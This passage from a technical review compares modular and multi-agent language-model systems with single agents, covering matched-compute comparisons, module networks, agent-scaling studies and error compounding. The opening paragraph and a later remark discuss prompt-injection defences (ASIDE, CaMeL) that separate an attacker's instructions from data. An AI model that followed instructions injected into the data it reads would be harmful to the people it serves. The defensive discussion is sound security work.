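ASIDE also relies on the surrounding program to label each piece of text. Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, where the labels are clear. In a longer job, an orchestrator's notes might combine the clerk's request with a summary of the invoice. Deciding which parts of those notes count as data requires a record of where each part came from, like the one CaMeL's interpreter keeps.

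## How modular systems compare with monolithic ones

Defences against prompt injection make a system more secure, but it completes somewhat fewer tasks. Dividing a system into parts may also change its accuracy, its cost and how well it handles new cases. Many published comparisons cannot isolate these effects because the modular system also had stronger models, more computation or more tools.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

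Suppose the invoice assistant handles 92% of invoices correctly and a monolithic model handles 85%. The seven-point difference might come from the division into modules, but it might also come from supplier records that only the assistant can search, an image reader already trained on a million receipts, or the chance to read an invoice a second time, which the monolithic model didn't have. To isolate the effect of the division, a study has to give both systems equally strong models and the same training data, computation and tools.

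Several experiments fail on one of these points. Crawford and colleagues' modules received training that LeNet did not, and AOrchestra cost far more per task than ReAct.

Computation is especially hard to match because it has several measures. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six: reasoning tokens, all tokens read and written, money, time, independent attempts, and tool calls. Two designs will rarely match on all six, so the paper proposes a rule that depends on which design performs better. If a group of communicating agents does no better than a single model that used no more resources, communication did not help. If the group does better, the result counts in its favour only when the single model had at least as many resources available.

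### Module networks on unseen pairs

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural module networks can handle new combinations of familiar objects. Each example paired a picture of five letters or digits with a question about whether one character was left of, right of, above or below another, such as "Is there an A left of a B?"

With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character. Training therefore covered 36 × 4 = 144 questions, and the test used the other 4,896. Every version had a million training examples, so the networks had plenty of pictures and were short only of character combinations.

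The module networks all had three modules of the same kind, connected in different ways. In a tree, one module processes the picture for the first character, another processes it for the second, and the third combines their outputs to judge the relation. In a chain, each module passes its result to the next. The table gives the errors on unseen pairs in the hardest version.

| Network | Errors |
|---|---|
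| Modules in a tree | Close to 0% |
| MAC, a general network for visual reasoning | 14% |
| FiLM, another general network | 35% |
| Modules in a chain | Nearly 50%, or little better than guessing |

The tree and the chain had the same kind of modules and the same training data, so the layout explains the gap between them. The chain had little difficulty when training included every pair. On new pairs, a modular network with the wrong layout did worse than non-modular networks.

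The comparison with MAC and FiLM is less even, because the tree's designer built in the knowledge that the system should locate two objects separately. MAC sometimes learned a similar division. In 3 of 15 runs its error rate was only about 0.5%, and in successful runs some of its units responded mainly to the first character and others to the second. Its average error also fell to 0.5% when each character had 18 partners in training, so more varied data provided much of the benefit of the designed layout.

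Bahdanau and colleagues then let a network learn whether to use the tree or the chain. With one type of module, the result depended heavily on the initial probability of using the tree. Networks that started at 10% never learned to use the tree and had an error rate of 32%. Starting at 50% led to 1.6% errors, and starting at 90% led to 0.2%. A realistic problem has a vast number of possible layouts, so the right one would usually start below 10%. In another test, they fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to respond to. Errors averaged 27% when each character had one partner and 2.8% when it had two.

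Later researchers also found that training often fails to discover a good division. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), by Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie, used artificial data with known rules and found that modular networks trained as a whole fell short of what the same designs could achieve with the right division. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) reports earlier evidence that modules become coupled and do not specialise usefully unless training includes strong regularisers, which are extra terms that favour some solutions over others. All these networks are tiny by present standards, so the results may not carry over to language models.

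### One agent or several

Studies of language models usually compare a single agent with a group of agents. The single agent can search the web or run code, so it already has modules. These studies therefore test whether dividing the reasoning among several models helps, not whether tools are useful.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tests 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and the same tools and prompts for every design. In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. The centralised design has an orchestrator, the decentralised design has agents debate, and the hybrid design combines an orchestrator with debate.

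| Task | One agent | Best group | Relative change, worst to best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | −19% to +2% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −15% to −2% |
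| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −70% to −39% |

Records of individual runs suggest that the results differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide among agents than others. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, while a centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

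It isn't clear whether Kim and colleagues gave every design the same amount of computation. They write that all designs had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, but also that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent. Those multiples equal the ratios of turns taken, so they may have written "tokens" where they meant "turns". However, they report that a centralised group achieved less than a third as many successes per token as one agent, although the two had nearly the same success rate, which suggests that the group did use more tokens. If groups used more, their worse performance in Minecraft is stronger evidence against them, and some of their gain in finance may come from extra computation. Giving a single agent several attempts at the financial tasks would help to show whether it does.

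Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of a larger group is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to about 45%. They call this saturation their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than that. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 loses its significance when the analysis allows for having only six benchmarks. What survives is the positive link between a single agent's score on a task and the scores of the systems on it, which is a different claim. The table also has exceptions. Debate helped with office work, where one agent already scored 62.9%, and hardly any design helped with command-line jobs, where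 it scored 34.4%.

Sub-agent quality mattered more than orchestrator quality. On the web research tasks, a centralised group with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator beat the reverse arrangement in all three model families. E3-Orch also gained far more from better executors than from better control.

Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five under an orchestrator. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, although the total kept rising. The owner pays for the total, and low token use per agent does not show that eight agents produce better software.

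A 2025 taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues identifies 14 kinds of failure in groups of agents. Kim and colleagues use its three broad categories: poor specification, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. They found coordination failures in 1.8% of cases under an orchestrator and 12.4% in hybrid groups. Systems with an orchestrator also overlooked facts they had already established less often than single agents did, at a rate of 8.3% compared with 15.8% to 25.2%.

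### The same budget for both

There is a mathematical reason to expect a single model to do at least as well as a group with the same information. Suppose the image reader passes only text to the extractor. If a 3 was smudged, the text may say 8 with no sign of doubt. A model that has the picture could write the same text for itself and then do whatever the extractor does, so in principle it never has to do worse. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this as

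I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where Y is the right answer, C is the full context, M is the messages computed from it, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality concerns the best possible use of the context, and real models often overlook things in a long one.

They tested the prediction with four models and five group designs on questions that require several facts. Each system had the same cap on reasoning tokens. These are the average scores for the single agent and two of the groups.

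| Cap on reasoning tokens | One agent | Planner with workers in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. With more, the single agent usually matched or beat the groups, and it often used fewer tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. On the harder set of questions, with a 5,000-token cap, it scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% alone, though prompting it to analyse the question first raised its solo score to 45.5%.

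When Tran and Kiela deliberately replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequence of workers. At 70%, the sequence did clearly better. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. Their tests involved no tools, so the results do not contradict the gains that Kim and colleagues found in financial research.

A vote is another way to spend the same budget. In self-consistency, a model answers a question several times and a program picks the most common answer, with no communication between attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many such answers cost as much as a debate. For K agents and T rounds, the number is

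k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. A debate among five agents over two rounds, with prompts as long as the answers, costs as much as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 separate answers, because each agent also has to read what the others wrote.

A vote among several answers can outperform a debate between agents while using much less computation. In results from Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the answers the agents gave before debating, so the debate added computation and made the result worse. Across nine published studies, groups of agents averaged 4.2 points lower than single models given repeated attempts or a similar budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a group had beaten a single attempt, the lead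 disappeared once the single model could also make repeated attempts.

Discussion can lower accuracy because agents give up right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose each round corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. If half the agents start out right, a round changes the share of right answers by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1, a gain of 10 percentage points. If 80% start out right, the change is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1, a loss of 2 points. The two effects balance when 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of the agents start out right. This could be one reason groups help less as single models improve, although the threshold depends on how easily agents change their answers.

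*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about groups. It compares self-consistency, self-refinement, debate and Mixture-of-Agents at matched computation, and finds that the groups are more efficient when their settings are well chosen and that Mixture-of-Agents is the best. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, neither debate nor Mixture-of-Agents beat self-consistency at equal tokens on MMLU-Pro, a set of general knowledge questions. The studies may disagree partly because they measure computation differently. The study that favours groups criticises measures that ignore the time a computer spends moving data in memory, which token counts do not capture. It also finds that using a larger model can be both better and more efficient than using extra computation on a smaller one.

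Anthropic's research assistant uses an orchestrator that sends out sub-agents to search in parallel. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report that such a system uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic itself attributes much of the advantage of such systems to the extra computation. The result may still be worth the price to a company, but it doesn't show that dividing the work is better than letting one agent work longer.

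### Long jobs and fresh contexts

The mathematical case for a single model assumes that the model uses its whole context well. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate what happens if it makes more mistakes as its context grows. They compare one agent that carries the whole history of a job with several agents that each do a few steps and pass on a summary. Shorter contexts reduce errors, but each handoff can lose important information.

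Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction at a time. They assume that a step with c tokens in context succeeds with probability e^(−g), where

g = 0.002 + 0.000005c

The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the total of the g values, which means it causes about 2% of jobs to fail. For a single agent, step t has g = 0.007 + 0.002t, so 20 steps add up to 0.56 and the job succeeds with probability e^(−0.56), or 57%. Four agents with five steps each have a total of 0.34, including three handoffs, and succeed 71% of the time. The same calculation gives these results for other lengths.

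| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose these values to illustrate the model. They then measured the real effects of context and handoffs with one language model on one ledger task, and used the measurements to predict that divided work would start to do better at a length of 10 steps. It did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They did not test lengths below 20 steps, so they did not confirm where the crossover occurs.

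This is good evidence that a fresh context helps with long jobs, but a single agent can get one by summarising its notes, dropping the originals and continuing. It then risks losing information in the summary, much as a group of agents does at a handoff.

In an extreme case, Meyerson and colleagues completed a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Each model call chose one move, and several calls voted on every move until one answer was far enough ahead. Without such checks, even a system that averaged one error per million steps would finish correctly in only 37% of attempts. The puzzle provides an unusually good interface between calls, because the positions of the discs contain everything the next call needs from earlier steps.

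### How errors build up

Most jobs have fewer steps and less reliable modules. Suppose an invoice passes through five modules in series, each right 95% of the time, and one error spoils the result. The whole chain succeeds with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77%. Now suppose a check after each module catches 80% of its errors, raises no false alarms and allows one retry. A module then succeeds either at the first attempt or after a caught error:

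0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

The chain succeeds with probability 0.988⁵, or about 94%. Retries add only about 0.2 module runs per invoice, though the five checks also add some overhead.

A single check at the end, equally good at catching errors, would do nearly as well. If it could trigger one repeat of the whole job, the success rate would be 0.774 + 0.226 × 0.80 × 0.774, or 91%. But the repeats would add about 0.9 module runs per invoice, because they also rerun the modules that were right. Checking each module separately avoids much of this repeated work, which matters more when the modules are expensive to run.

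These figures assume that errors are independent. Each module has a 95% chance of success regardless of earlier errors, and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Real errors often have a common cause. If a total is unreadable, the module reading it may fail the same way twice. If retries succeed only half the time, a module's success rate falls to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.97 and the chain's to 86%. If retries never succeed, the chain's success rate returns to 77%, although the company knows about most of the failures.

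Shared causes of failure can also make a chain more reliable than the simple calculation suggests. If all five modules fail on exactly the same 5% of invoices, the chain succeeds 95% of the time even without checks. In a long job with a language model, an early mistake can instead make later ones more likely, because the mistake stays in the context.

Communication between agents can catch errors. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent groups and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, but these figures use the tokens in run records to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, which is only 1.18 times as many failures. The independent groups also had no vote or other way to compare answers, so their results may not apply to agents that work separately but have their answers checked.

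### Designed parts and general methods

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computation eventually overtake systems built on researchers' own knowledge. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. In speech recognition, simpler statistical methods were already outperforming such systems in the 1970s, when Hearsay-II was developed.

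The recent evidence partly supports Sutton. MAC no longer needed a designed layout once it had enough combinations to learn from, and groups of agents lost much of their apparent lead when a single model had the same budget. When Tran and Kiela compared successive versions of Gemini without a token cap, both systems improved with stronger versions, but the single agent still matched or slightly outperformed the sequence of workers. The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' study date from 2025, so better single agents may since have closed some of the gap in financial analysis.

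Sutton's argument is about structure that people design, so it doesn't rule out structure that a system learns. For example, ToolOrchestra's orchestrator learned when to call other models, and its training used a general method. The argument also doesn't require a language model to learn what an exact tool already does, such as playing chess well when it can call a chess engine.

Another objection to modular systems is that good divisions are hard to find. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that interfaces are a scarce resource and that people rarely find new ways to split a problem neatly. He gives this as one reason large organisations work so badly. It is also hard to judge a specialist's work without some of the specialist's knowledge. In the invoice assistant, the best answer to misread totals may be to ask suppliers for electronic invoices, but a sub-agent told to improve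 the image reader would probably never propose this.

The experiments fit Wentworth's view well. Bahdanau and colleagues' networks often failed to find the tree, even when there was only one alternative. Anchan and Sen report that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six frameworks that organise groups of agents automatically. Self-consistency beat them on almost every task, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Yet when an expert divided up one task that involved a lot of context, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automatic frameworks failed on it. A good division can therefore improve results greatly, even with a strong model, but current methods do not find one reliably.

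Losing information at the interfaces between modules hurts performance, but how much depends on the task. In Tran and Kiela's more detailed analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the sequence of workers was right on 72. The workers explored more possibilities but also drifted from the question, and in 23 cases they wrote down the right answer and then left it out of their final one. CaMeL withholds information from its planner by design, because the same restriction blocks an attacker's instructions.

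Reuse is one claimed advantage of modular systems, and the evidence for it is solid but narrow. E3-Orch could switch to better executors without retraining, and Chang and colleagues' market reused its frozen skills for a new goal. Neither study compared the effort of changing a modular system with the effort of giving a monolithic model a new instruction, which may take none.

Local repair has more direct support. GraSP did somewhat better with local repairs than with completely new plans, and the invoice calculation shows how repeating one module can save work. The advantage depends on a check that can locate the error. A single agent can also redo one step, so the benefit comes from having clear steps, which a designer can provide without using several agents.

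The case that modular systems are easier to inspect is weakened by the fact that single agents can be diagnosed in much the same way. Cemri and colleagues report that people classified the failures of agent groups fairly consistently from their records, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tran and Kiela were able to diagnose single agents by reading their reasoning. In 9 of the 72 cases that only the workers solved, the single Gemini agent had written the right answer in its reasoning and then failed to give it. A module's recorded output is more useful than such reasoning when it has a fixed form, like the extractor's five fields, because an ordinary program can check it.

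The evidence for parallel work is strongest when parts of a task need different information and do not have to wait for one another. Groups of agents gained the most on financial analysis, which fits that description, and lost the most on Minecraft crafting, which does not. If three searches take four minutes each, three sub-agents can finish them in four minutes instead of twelve. A single agent that can start several searches at once would save the same time and have all three results in one context when it writes the answer.
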